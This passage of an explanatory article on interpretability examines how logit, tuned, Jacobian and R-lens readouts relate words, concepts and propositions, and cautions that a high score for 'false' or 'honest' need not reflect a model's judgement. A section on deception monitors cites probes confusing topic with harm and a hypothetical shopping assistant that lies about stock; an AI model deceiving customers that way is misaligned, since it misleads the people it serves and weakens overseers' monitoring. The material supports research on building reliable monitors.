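# Words and concepts in model internals: when a reading of "true" or "honest" reflects more than the word

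## How does representing a word differ from representing a proposition?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. As it works, it computes many intermediate numbers, and whoever runs the model can record them. Interpretability researchers use these recordings to explain what the model is doing. Often they find that the numbers at some point in the processing score high for a word such as "false", "deceive" or "honest", and they infer that the model has judged a claim false, intends to deceive, or is being honest.

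A high score for the word "false" doesn't reliably show that a model treats a claim as false. The word may score high only because it appeared in the prompt, and a model may treat a claim as false without "false" scoring high anywhere. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced, and some care in distinguishing words, concepts and propositions, which ordinary talk often treats as the same thing.

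### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "false" is usually a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) looks for traces of dictionary words and their grammatical endings inside language models. When a word is split, it takes its reading at the last token, because earlier research found the whole word's meaning there.

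For each token position the model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), the residual stream. The layers, which are the successive stages of computation, read from this vector and add to it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. In outline, a single run through the network, or forward pass, looks like this:

```
text             Paris       is        in
                   |          |         |
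first vector       o          o         o    which token is this?
                   |          |         |
layers 1 to 32     + -------> + ------> +    each layer adds to the
                   |          |         |    vector; information
last vector        o          o         o    moves only rightwards

|
unembedding                 a score for every token
matrix                      in the vocabulary

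|
prediction                           "France"
```

The 32 layers are those of Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) takes apart. Its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position. Every layer has two parts that write to the stream: attention, which fetches information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) condenses the process into one line:

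$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)})$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $g$ is what the layer computes from that position and the ones before it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next.

A language model's activations are easy to interpret at the first and last layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and the vector at the last layer yields the next-token prediction after one multiplication. Any interpretation of the text has to happen in the layers between, where activations have no ready translation into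 words. Vocabulary readouts are meant to provide one by turning an intermediate activation into a ranked list of tokens.

### A concept as a direction

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of this assumption to a 2013 finding about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Roughly the same vector therefore separates male from female in both pairs, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. In the general form given by *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each active concept has its own vector, and the model's hidden state is their sum, $h = c_1 + c_2 +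 \ldots + c_n$. Many probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled activations, are designed to find one such direction.

The linear representation hypothesis remains a hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues are quite critical of it. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, and evidence for it in one model and dataset doesn't guarantee that it holds in another. The vector arithmetic behind analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen" also proved fragile. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

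A probe's result also depends on which concept the researcher tests for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The model did represent the board position, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their colour. A probe for falsehood could fail for the same reason.

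Pairs of words are a poor starting point for concepts like falsehood. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the change from untruthful to truthful depends on context, and that individual tokens cannot adequately represent it.

### Word, concept, proposition

A word form is a string such as "false". A concept is a meaning that different words can express, as "false", "untrue" and the German "falsch" do. A proposition is a complete content that can be true or false, such as that Paris is in Italy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that people can share as objects of belief and similar attitudes, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The encyclopedia's *Structured Propositions* (1997) gives the example of a German speaker who utters "Schnee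 ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white", who have said the same thing. Philosophers dispute whether propositions exist, but the dispute matters little for reading a model. A reading of a claim should stay the same under any translation or paraphrase that preserves the claim.

A set of active concepts does not determine a proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Simply adding concept vectors also ignores order, so "Rome is older than Paris" and "Paris is older than Rome" would have the same sum unless the vectors also encoded each city's role. Chalmers describes an attempt by Feng and colleagues (2024) to recover this structure. One probe identifies names in a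 text, another identifies countries, and a third matches names to countries. Together they produce a statement, such as "Greg lives in Italy", while the first two alone would produce only the separate items "Greg" and "Italy". So far this works for small, regimented worlds.

A model can also represent a proposition without judging whether it is true. A model that reads "Suppose Paris were in Italy" has to represent the proposition to reason from it, but doesn't have to accept it. Chalmers calls belief, desire and supposition attitudes to a proposition, and stresses that the attitude matters, because a model that believes a disaster has happened is in a very different state from one that has the disaster as its goal. "The model has judged this claim false" is therefore a far stronger statement than "the concept of falsehood is active", which is stronger than "the numbers score high for the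 word 'false'".

### Using a word and mentioning it

Speakers mostly use words to talk about the world, but sometimes they mention a word to talk about the word itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), someone who says "Jim went to Paris" uses "Jim" to refer to a person, while someone who says "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name. Swapping in a synonym can help distinguish the two. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", even though the two mean the same, so the sentence is about the word.

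Punctuation doesn't reliably show whether a speaker is using a word or mentioning it. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) gives the example "Steve has five letters", which could be about the spelling of a name or about a man's mail. A speaker can also use and mention words at the same time, as when a newspaper reports that a court found that a law's wording "makes no sense". People constantly talk about language with chatbots. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, count any instruction that refers to communication as talk about language, even "Tell me a joke."

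Judging by their answers alone, language models have sometimes confused mentioning a phrase with using it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models of the time hateful or misleading posts, along with replies that repeated the offending phrases to rebut them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged as harmful about 16% of the replies where it got the distinction wrong, compared with under 5% of those where it got it right.

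### Four sentences and two errors

Four short sentences pull the word "false" apart from falsehood.

| Sentence | Contains the word "false"? | Raises the false claim that Paris is in Italy? | Is the sentence itself false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "false" has five letters. | yes | no | no |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | yes | yes |
| It is false that Paris is in Italy. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is in France. | no | no | no |

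A lexical feature responds to a word form whatever the word means, so one for "false" should score high on "The word 'false' has five letters" and "It is false that Paris is in Italy". A reading of the model's verdict that the claim "Paris is in Italy" is false should score high on both that sentence and "It is false that Paris is in Italy", since both contain the claim. A detector of false statements should score high only on "Paris is in Italy", because the other two sentences are true. Comparing only "It is false that Paris is in Italy" with "Paris is in France" cannot distinguish the lexical feature from the verdict, since both should score high on the first and low on the second. Adding "Paris is in Italy" distinguishes them, because only the verdict should score high there. The sentence about spelling is a second check, on which only the lexical feature should score high.

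A reading can go wrong in two ways. It may be high because the word is present, even though the model isn't using the concept, as when a remark about the spelling of "false" triggers a falsehood detector. It may also be low when the model is using the concept, as when the model treats "Paris is in Italy" as false but no word for falsehood appears in the readout.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the effect of word form with a similar four-way comparison, using words with several meanings, such as "bank". They paired sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, a meaning but not the word, both, or neither, and measured how similar the model's neuron activity was within each pair. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. The excess shrank with depth. Across the layers of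 GPT-2, a small early model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 of the range between "both" and "neither". The test covered the senses of single words and did not examine how models handle whole claims, but it gives a reason to suspect first that a reading from an early layer reflects the word.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how the opposite error can arise, because a readout can omit the word for a property the model is relying on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after two different questions. When asked to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top words of the readout anywhere in the passage. When asked which part of speech would come next, it again answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

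Information moves only from left to right in the model, so at the token "false" in "It is false that Paris is in Italy", the model has no information about the words that follow. A high score for "false" at that token therefore cannot reflect whether Paris is in Italy. The earliest token where a score could reflect this is "Italy".

### The word about to be said

A word may also score high because the model is about to write it. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the readout ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word. The token being read, the concept held and the next token all differed at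 that position. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: the trace of a word the model was told to think about faded to baseline by the final layer, and so had effectively no influence on the output.

This confusion is easy to make with words like "false" because they are also common answers. If the prompt is "True or false: Paris is in Italy?", a high score for "false" in the last layers may only reflect that the model is about to output that word. With a yes-or-no prompt, the model would have expressed the same judgement as "no".

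### What a monitor has to get right

Companies already run classifiers alongside their models to flag dangerous requests and replies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors as standard for frontier models and presents probes on activations as a promising alternative to monitors that read the text, which can be slow and costly. A monitor for deception must not go off whenever someone asks for help with a spy novel. It must also catch a shopping assistant that tells a customer an item is in stock when its own records show otherwise, even if neither of them uses a word for lying. Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it, and the same could be true of some deception.

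*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows that probes can make a related and serious error, confusing a request's topic with its harmfulness. Schwarz fitted probes in five open models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On broad test data, their AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request outscores a random harmless one, was at least 0.996. He then tested them on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, where one asked for a harmful act and the other for legitimate work. AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. The errors came more from shared subject matter than from any single word, so this case only partly illustrates the difference between a word and a concept. When Schwarz trained probes on matched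 pairs instead, they separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones in all three models where he tried it.

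## What does projecting an activation onto the vocabulary measure?

Every vocabulary readout ends by multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row of numbers for each token, and ranking the tokens by the resulting scores. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the vector, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. Readouts differ in how they treat the activation before this step, and that treatment determines whether a high score for "false" reflects the next word, a word that might come later, or little more than noise.

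### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves the activation as it is and applies the model's own last steps to it, as if no layers remained:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, "norm" is the rescaling the model performs before its final multiplication, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and tried it on GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of the right part of speech and then better guesses, and the ranking often came close to the model's final prediction well before the last layer.

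Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector equals the intermediate one plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). It therefore shows what the model would predict next if the remaining layers added nothing.

Projecting an intermediate activation onto the vocabulary is not guaranteed to give a meaningful result. nostalgebraist observed that a model could rotate the vector at every layer before doing anything else and still make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, but the logit lens would return gibberish. Ordinary models are less likely to behave this way because their layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes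 over a few big ones.

These tendencies are weaker in some models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. In GPT-2, the readouts almost never resembled the input token, but in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the input token was often ranked first in more than half the layers. In models like these two, a high score for "false" at the token "false" may reflect only the input token.

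The logit lens also favours some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of GPT-Neo's real predictions. At most layers, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both problems. It adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

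$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The matrix can undo a rotation or other change of coordinates, and the constant approximates what the later layers add on average. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, and then adjusts the matrix and the constant to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training needs no labelled data because the target is the model's own output. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the output better.

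The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which can differ from what an activation represents. If an activation holds a step on the way to an answer, the lens does better in training by giving the answer than by giving the step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer a question with "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the last layer is 100. "Mars" appeared only lower in its list.

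In the first third of the model, the tuned lens hardly depends on the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix there was effectively still the identity, and that its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant it adds, which is the same for every text. A word near the top of the tuned lens's output in those layers is therefore poor evidence about the input text, and even weaker evidence about anything the model has inferred from it.

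### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of a final-layer vector changes as one coordinate of an earlier activation changes. The procedure for a given layer has four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage of text and record its activations.
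2. Compute the derivatives of the final-layer vectors, at the current position and at every later one, with respect to the activation.
3. Average these tables over the positions in the passage, and then over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.
4. Multiply any new activation by the averaged table before applying the model's last steps.

In symbols, where $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at position $t$, $L$ is the last layer, and $s$ is the same position or a later one:

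$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; s \geq t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_L(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to output a word with that prompt's particular use of the word. Averaging the Jacobians over many prompts is meant to keep only the general disposition.

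A high J-lens score for "false" therefore means that the activation points in a direction that, across ordinary text, tends to make "false" more likely now or later. But the table is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't describe what the later layers will do with the activation in a particular prompt. The lens also applies derivatives, which describe the effects of small changes, to the whole activation. And the average covers all kinds of text, so it doesn't separate verdicts on claims from true-or-false quizzes or unrelated uses such as "false teeth".

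### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words. The row for "Paris" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "false" is $(0, 1)$. The activation at a middle layer is $h = (1, 0)$. We can skip the normalisation step because every vector here has length 1.

The logit lens takes inner products directly. "Paris" scores $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$ and "false" scores $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 0$. Softmax converts these scores to 73% for "Paris" and 27% for "false".

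Now suppose the later layers turn the vector by 90 degrees, so that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the same activation, the J-lens scores "Paris" 0 and "false" 1, so the percentages swap. You can also see this by multiplying $W_U$ by $J$, which gives the direction the J-lens uses for each word at this layer. For "false" that direction is $(1, 0)$, which is the direction the logit lens uses for "Paris".

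The J-lens gives the better description here because the later layers rotate the vector. But if they rotated it by 90 degrees one way on half of all prompts and the other way on the rest, the two tables would average to a table of zeros, and the J-lens would score both words 0 for every activation. On each prompt, the activation would still strongly affect the score of "false", raising it on one half of the prompts and lowering it on the other. The J-lens would miss this effect because its direction is not consistent across prompts.

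### Derivatives or regression?

Both the tuned lens and the J-lens replace the remaining layers with a fixed linear map. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why he thinks derivatives give a better map than regression. Regression fits the map to the model's final vectors, so it picks up everything that tends to go with the current content. If an activation encodes basketball, later layers will compute other things related to basketball, and the regression will include them. A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off this further processing, so it should stay closer to what the activation holds now.

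Suppose the later layers of the two-word model, besides rotating the vector, add $(3, 0)$ whenever its first coordinate is above 0.5. With $h = (1, 0)$, the final vector is now $(0, 1) + (3, 0) = (3, 1)$, so the model writes "Paris". A tiny change to $h$ doesn't bring its first coordinate below 0.5, so the derivative at $h$ is still the rotation alone and still points to "false". A tuned lens would learn from many examples that activations like this one come before "Paris", and would rank "Paris" first.

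However, the J-lens uses an average of derivatives, and averaging can undo the difference. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the case mathematically. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions, and treat it as a function $f$ of the activation $h$. If $p$ is the probability density of activations, integration by parts gives

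$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\left[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^\top\right]$$

The average derivative thus depends on how the function's values go together with the changes in density. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions), $\nabla \log p(h)$ is a linear function of $h$, and the equation reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression of $y$ on $h$. So if activations were Gaussian, averaging derivatives would produce the same matrix as regression on the same target, and Nanda's contrast would disappear.

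In the threshold example, if the jump at 0.5 is a steep slope instead of a sudden step, a few activations will lie on the slope and have very large derivatives, so the average derivative will reflect the jump. Nanda's argument holds for a single derivative taken away from the slope, but not necessarily for the average.

Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the two methods can still differ. Yan and colleagues estimated the gap in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that it shrinks towards the output. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a J-lens and a regression-based lens to the same English texts on the related model Qwen3.5-9B. The two lenses ranked different tokens first on 49–92% of prompts, depending on the layer. The choice of lens therefore affects the result, but this comparison doesn't establish which lens is right.

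The J-lens may also do better because it includes later words. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly come later. On Nanda's reading of the Anthropic team's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement came from later positions. If so, the tuned lens may do worse partly because it targets only the next token.

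### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt. Each required the model to compute a known intermediate concept that neither appeared in the prompt nor was the predicted output. The prompts covered multi-step questions (like the one about Mars), misspelled words, arithmetic, rhymes, other languages, and passages that evoke an unnamed concept. For each lens, they measured how often the expected word reached the top of the list at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, though it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens on multi-step questions and unnamed concepts. The tuned lens came last, and the expected word almost never reached the top of its list for rhymes and unnamed concepts. On the other four kinds of prompt, the J-lens was well ahead of the logit lens.

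The differences depended heavily on depth:

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | noise | noise | mostly its constant |
| about 38–58 | intermediate steps begin to appear | mostly noise | coming output |
| about 62–92 | intermediate steps | intermediate steps, increasingly like the J-lens | coming output |
| last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

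The ranking was reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, behind the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, since the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output. In support, they report that removing a J-lens direction on multi-step questions disturbed the model's answer about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

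A lens can give a useful reading even when it rarely matches the model's output. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and used a J-lens to carry an activation across 39 layers. Over that distance, the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, yet "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, ranked first. Across so many layers, most of the derivatives differ from prompt to prompt and cancel, as in the two-word example, but a few directions are consistent enough to remain.

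The same study shows that a lens can miss content that is present in an activation. The model Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times in succession. A J-lens aimed at its final layer showed only punctuation throughout the first three rounds. When Wang and Reid fitted lenses aimed at the end of each round, meaningful words appeared from the second round onwards. The first lens had missed them because it couldn't map that content to the final layer.

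Nanda's team repeated much of the Anthropic work on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted to only 25 passages. According to the review, the results for other languages and misspelled words replicated. Scores for unnamed concepts looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than others. The results for rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate, possibly because the experimenters made mistakes or because the model was weaker than Claude.

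More worryingly, on the multi-step questions, swapping the final answer for another inside the model worked better than swapping the supposed intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like "France" and "Paris" had closely related directions. In that case, a high score for "France" might come from "Paris", the word the model was about to write, rather than from a separate reasoning step.

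An attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2 was less successful. The J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the small version's lens to 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference. Poor next-token prediction is consistent with the Claude results, but the J-lens also did worse on words one to five places ahead, at the one layer tested, which is harder to explain. However, the experiment didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens may have little to correct in such small models.

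Fitting a J-lens doesn't take much data or compute. Gurnee et al. found that a J-lens fitted on ten passages beat both other lenses, and that increasing the number to 1,000 brought only modest gains. He et al. fitted a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 passages in about 11 hours on a single graphics processor.

The choice of positions to average over may matter more than the number of passages. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) objects that the J-lens mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, and that some of the derivatives point to tokens the activation doesn't stand for. Yan and colleagues tested a remedy on Qwen3-8B by keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives. They counted the combinations of layer and position where an expected concept was among the top ten tokens. The average count per prompt rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Prompts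 in other languages gained the most, while multi-step questions didn't improve.

They also tried to separate readiness to say a word now from readiness to say it later. When they left out each position's effect on its own output, the lens predicted the next token less well, as expected, but the count for intermediate concepts also fell, from 18.7 to 15.0. The two kinds of readiness seem to share directions, so a J-lens score for "false" in the middle layers is not a clean measure of a thought the model is holding, even though the model may be far from writing the word.

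Most of these comparisons test whether a lens finds a concept that the model should be using, but not how often it lists a concept that the model isn't using. Nanda expects many such false alarms and wants better data on them. A commenter on his review tried using a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model silently follows a hint. It scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier that only weighs the words in the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. This is a single informal test, but it uses the right comparison, because a lens that outputs words should have to outperform a method that uses only the words in the text.

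### The early layers and the R-lens

The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, puts its informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38–92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the lens can't read.

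Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, argue for the second explanation. A derivative across many layers is the product of the derivatives of every step in between, so distortions can build up. The R-lens changes some of these factors. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, replaces the derivative of a curved function with a simpler multiplier, and splits the credit equally where the model multiplies two quantities. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains, this changes only the table that translates the model's activations into words, not the activations themselves.

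The R-lens can reveal related words many layers earlier than the J-lens. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. In the Michael Jordan sentence, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. Some words appeared only with the R-lens. At the token "Verona", "Italy" ranked first around layer 5 with the R-lens but never reached the top 1,000 with the J-lens. The R-lens's advantage was greatest in the largest model tested, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent in the smallest ones.

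These results are good evidence that early layers contain something readable, and they show again that a word's absence from a J-lens readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. But a word in an early readout may not be part of the model's reasoning. Blank and colleagues note that early R-lens readouts often give the current token or a similar one, such as "fifth" when the token is "fourth". "Japan" at "sushi" could be a step towards the answer "Tokyo", or an association that the model retrieves whenever it reads "sushi". In nearly every model, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did, which supports the first interpretation. Ruling out the second would also require testing sentences that mention sushi but in which Japan is irrelevant.

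### One row for each token

All these lenses end at $W_U$, whose rows correspond to tokens, so even with better translation between layers, the output is still a reading in individual tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this among the J-lens's main limitations, because many concepts take several tokens to express. Even when a concept has its own token, the reading can be ambiguous, because a token can have several meanings.

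He et al. give the example "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", where the logit lens scores "bug" far above "insect". But a software bug and a crawling bug share one row of $W_U$, so the score for "bug" doesn't show which is meant. The activation does distinguish the two meanings. The researchers broke the rows of $W_U$ into smaller components and looked at which ones contributed to a word's score. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight components per meaning were enough to identify the intended sense in new sentences with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

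The opposite problem arises when different words express one meaning. He et al. fitted one J-lens to English texts and another to Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations. In Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral, the two lenses ranked different tokens first on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting a lens to new texts in the same language changed the top token on only 1–10% of prompts. In one case, when Qwen3.5-9B was asked in Chinese for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

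When the lenses' top tokens differed, the same component still contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. So the top word in a readout depends partly on the texts a researcher used to fit the lens. This weakens the inference from the Claude experiments that the model works through Chinese prompts in English, which rests on English words appearing in the J-lens. Nanda had also suggested that English tokens might have longer rows in $W_U$, which would make them more likely to reach the top of any list.

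Even the unembedding matrix has to be learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took an activation from early in the training of Pythia-1B, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The matrix from that stage scored "is" above "are", but the matrix from the end of training, applied to the same activation, favoured the correct "are". In larger tests of this kind, a probe could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own matrix reflected this in its scores.

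For the claim that Paris is in Italy, a readout gives separate scores for "false", "untrue", "wrong" and their translations, but no score for the claim itself or for a verdict on it. A high score for "false" primarily shows that the activation lies in a direction that a particular lens associates with that word.

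## Do models hold concepts separately from the words for them?

A vocabulary readout represents an activation only as words, so it can't show on its own whether the activation carries a word or a meaning. Researchers test this by asking the model for the same meaning in another language, or by using the same word in another sense, and looking at what changes inside the model. Some of these experiments found components that carry meaning mostly independently of wording. Others found that shared wording explains more of the similarity between activations than shared meaning does. These findings are compatible because a concept can have its own directions and still make up only a small part of the activation.

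### English words on the way to Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English* whether Meta's Llama-2 models work in English internally when the prompt is in another language. About 90% of the models' training text was English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), to translate. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could follow one score per language. They applied the logit lens at the last position in every layer. They avoided the tuned lens because it would have skipped ahead to the Chinese answer.

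Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to uniform over 32,000 tokens | neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

So "flower" came to the top in the middle layers, and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. It would be natural to conclude that the model finds the English word first and then translates it. The last column is the researchers' reason for doubting this. Token energy measures how closely an activation $h$ lines up with the rows $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those rows line up with each other:

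$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average over } t \text{ of } \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{average over } s, t \text{ of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

During the English phase, token energy was as low as it had been when the readout was noise. Most of the activation therefore pointed in directions that have little to do with the next token. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where the activation represents a meaning and lies near all the tokens that could express it. English tokens lie nearest because the model saw so much English in training.

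This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Low token energy shows that much of the activation isn't about the next token, but not that this part is a concept, since it could also hold the context, the target language or grammatical information. The vocabulary matters too. When the task was only to repeat a word, the English word still rose first in most languages, but in Chinese the correct word rose alongside it. All the Chinese test words had their own tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

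Gurnee and colleagues also ran a causal test. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the J-lens showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the directions for these two tokens with those for "long" and "longer", Claude instead answered with the Chinese word for "long". Directions with English labels therefore affected a Chinese answer, but we'd expect this whether they carry a shared meaning or English words that the model then translates.

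### Heads that copy meanings

Better evidence for separate concepts comes from the parts of a model that copy text. When a word spans several tokens, the pieces often mean nothing alone. For example, Llama-2 may split "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained probes to recover the current token and earlier ones from an activation. At the last token of a long word or name, these tokens became harder to recover around layer 10. The researchers suspect the model has by then replaced the pieces with a single representation of the whole word.

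Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for the attention heads that move such representations around. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work side by side, and researchers already knew of "induction heads", which copy repeated text one token at a time. The team wanted to know whether other heads copy whole words. Their test works like this:

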